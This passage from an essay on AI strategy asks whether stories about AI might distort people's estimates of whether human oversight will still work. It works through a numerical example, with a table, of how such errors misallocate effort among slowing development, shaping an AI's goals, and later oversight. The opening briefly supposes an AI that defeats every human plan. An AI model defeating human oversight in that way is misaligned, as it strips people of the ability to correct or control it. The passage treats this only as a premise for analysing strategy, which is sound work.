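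If an AI defeats every human plan in a story, readers may conclude that people have no leverage, even in the years before such an AI exists. Detail could make that story seem too likely as well. No study seems to have tested this effect of detail on AI strategists either, so it would be unfair to assume that only stories with powerful presidents distort people's judgement.

### What a wrong estimate could cost

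An invented example shows when such an error would matter. Suppose a strategist can divide effort among three things. Each unit of effort on early choices, such as whether to slow development, adds 2 percentage points to the probability of a good outcome. Each unit on the AI's goals adds 3. Each unit on later human oversight adds 4 if oversight still works by then and nothing if it doesn't. If *r* is the chance that it still works, each unit on oversight adds 4*r* points on average.

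Oversight is the best use of effort if *r* is above 0.75 and the worst if *r* is below 0.5.

| Chance that oversight still works | Points per unit spent on oversight | Best use of effort | Points lost per unit by choosing oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Later oversight | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | The AI's goals | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | The AI's goals | 1.8 |

Suppose that the true value of *r* is 0.3 and the strategist has ten units to spend. If stories about capable presidents persuade her that it is 0.8, she spends everything on oversight and adds 12 points when she could have added 30. If they persuade her only that it is 0.6, she still spends everything on the AI's goals and adds the full 30. Establishing the third claim therefore requires evidence that stories raise people's confidence in oversight by enough to change what they do.

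Suppose instead that *r* is really 0.9, but stories about unstoppable AI persuade her it is 0.3. She puts all her effort into the AI's goals and adds 30 points when she could have added 36. This loss is smaller than in the first case only because of the figures chosen here. If the same stories convince her that nothing people do will help, she may make no effort and lose all 36 points.

In practice, the two kinds of work are less separate than this. The first few units spent on anything usually achieve more than later ones, so most strategists would divide their effort. Work on the AI's goals can also make oversight more likely to succeed, because people can more easily correct an AI that accepts correction. If ten units were already going into oversight and one more unit spent on the AI's goals raised *r* by 0.01, that unit would add 0.4 points through oversight, on top of the 3 it adds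 directly. Someone who is very unsure about *r* therefore has a reason to begin with the AI's goals.
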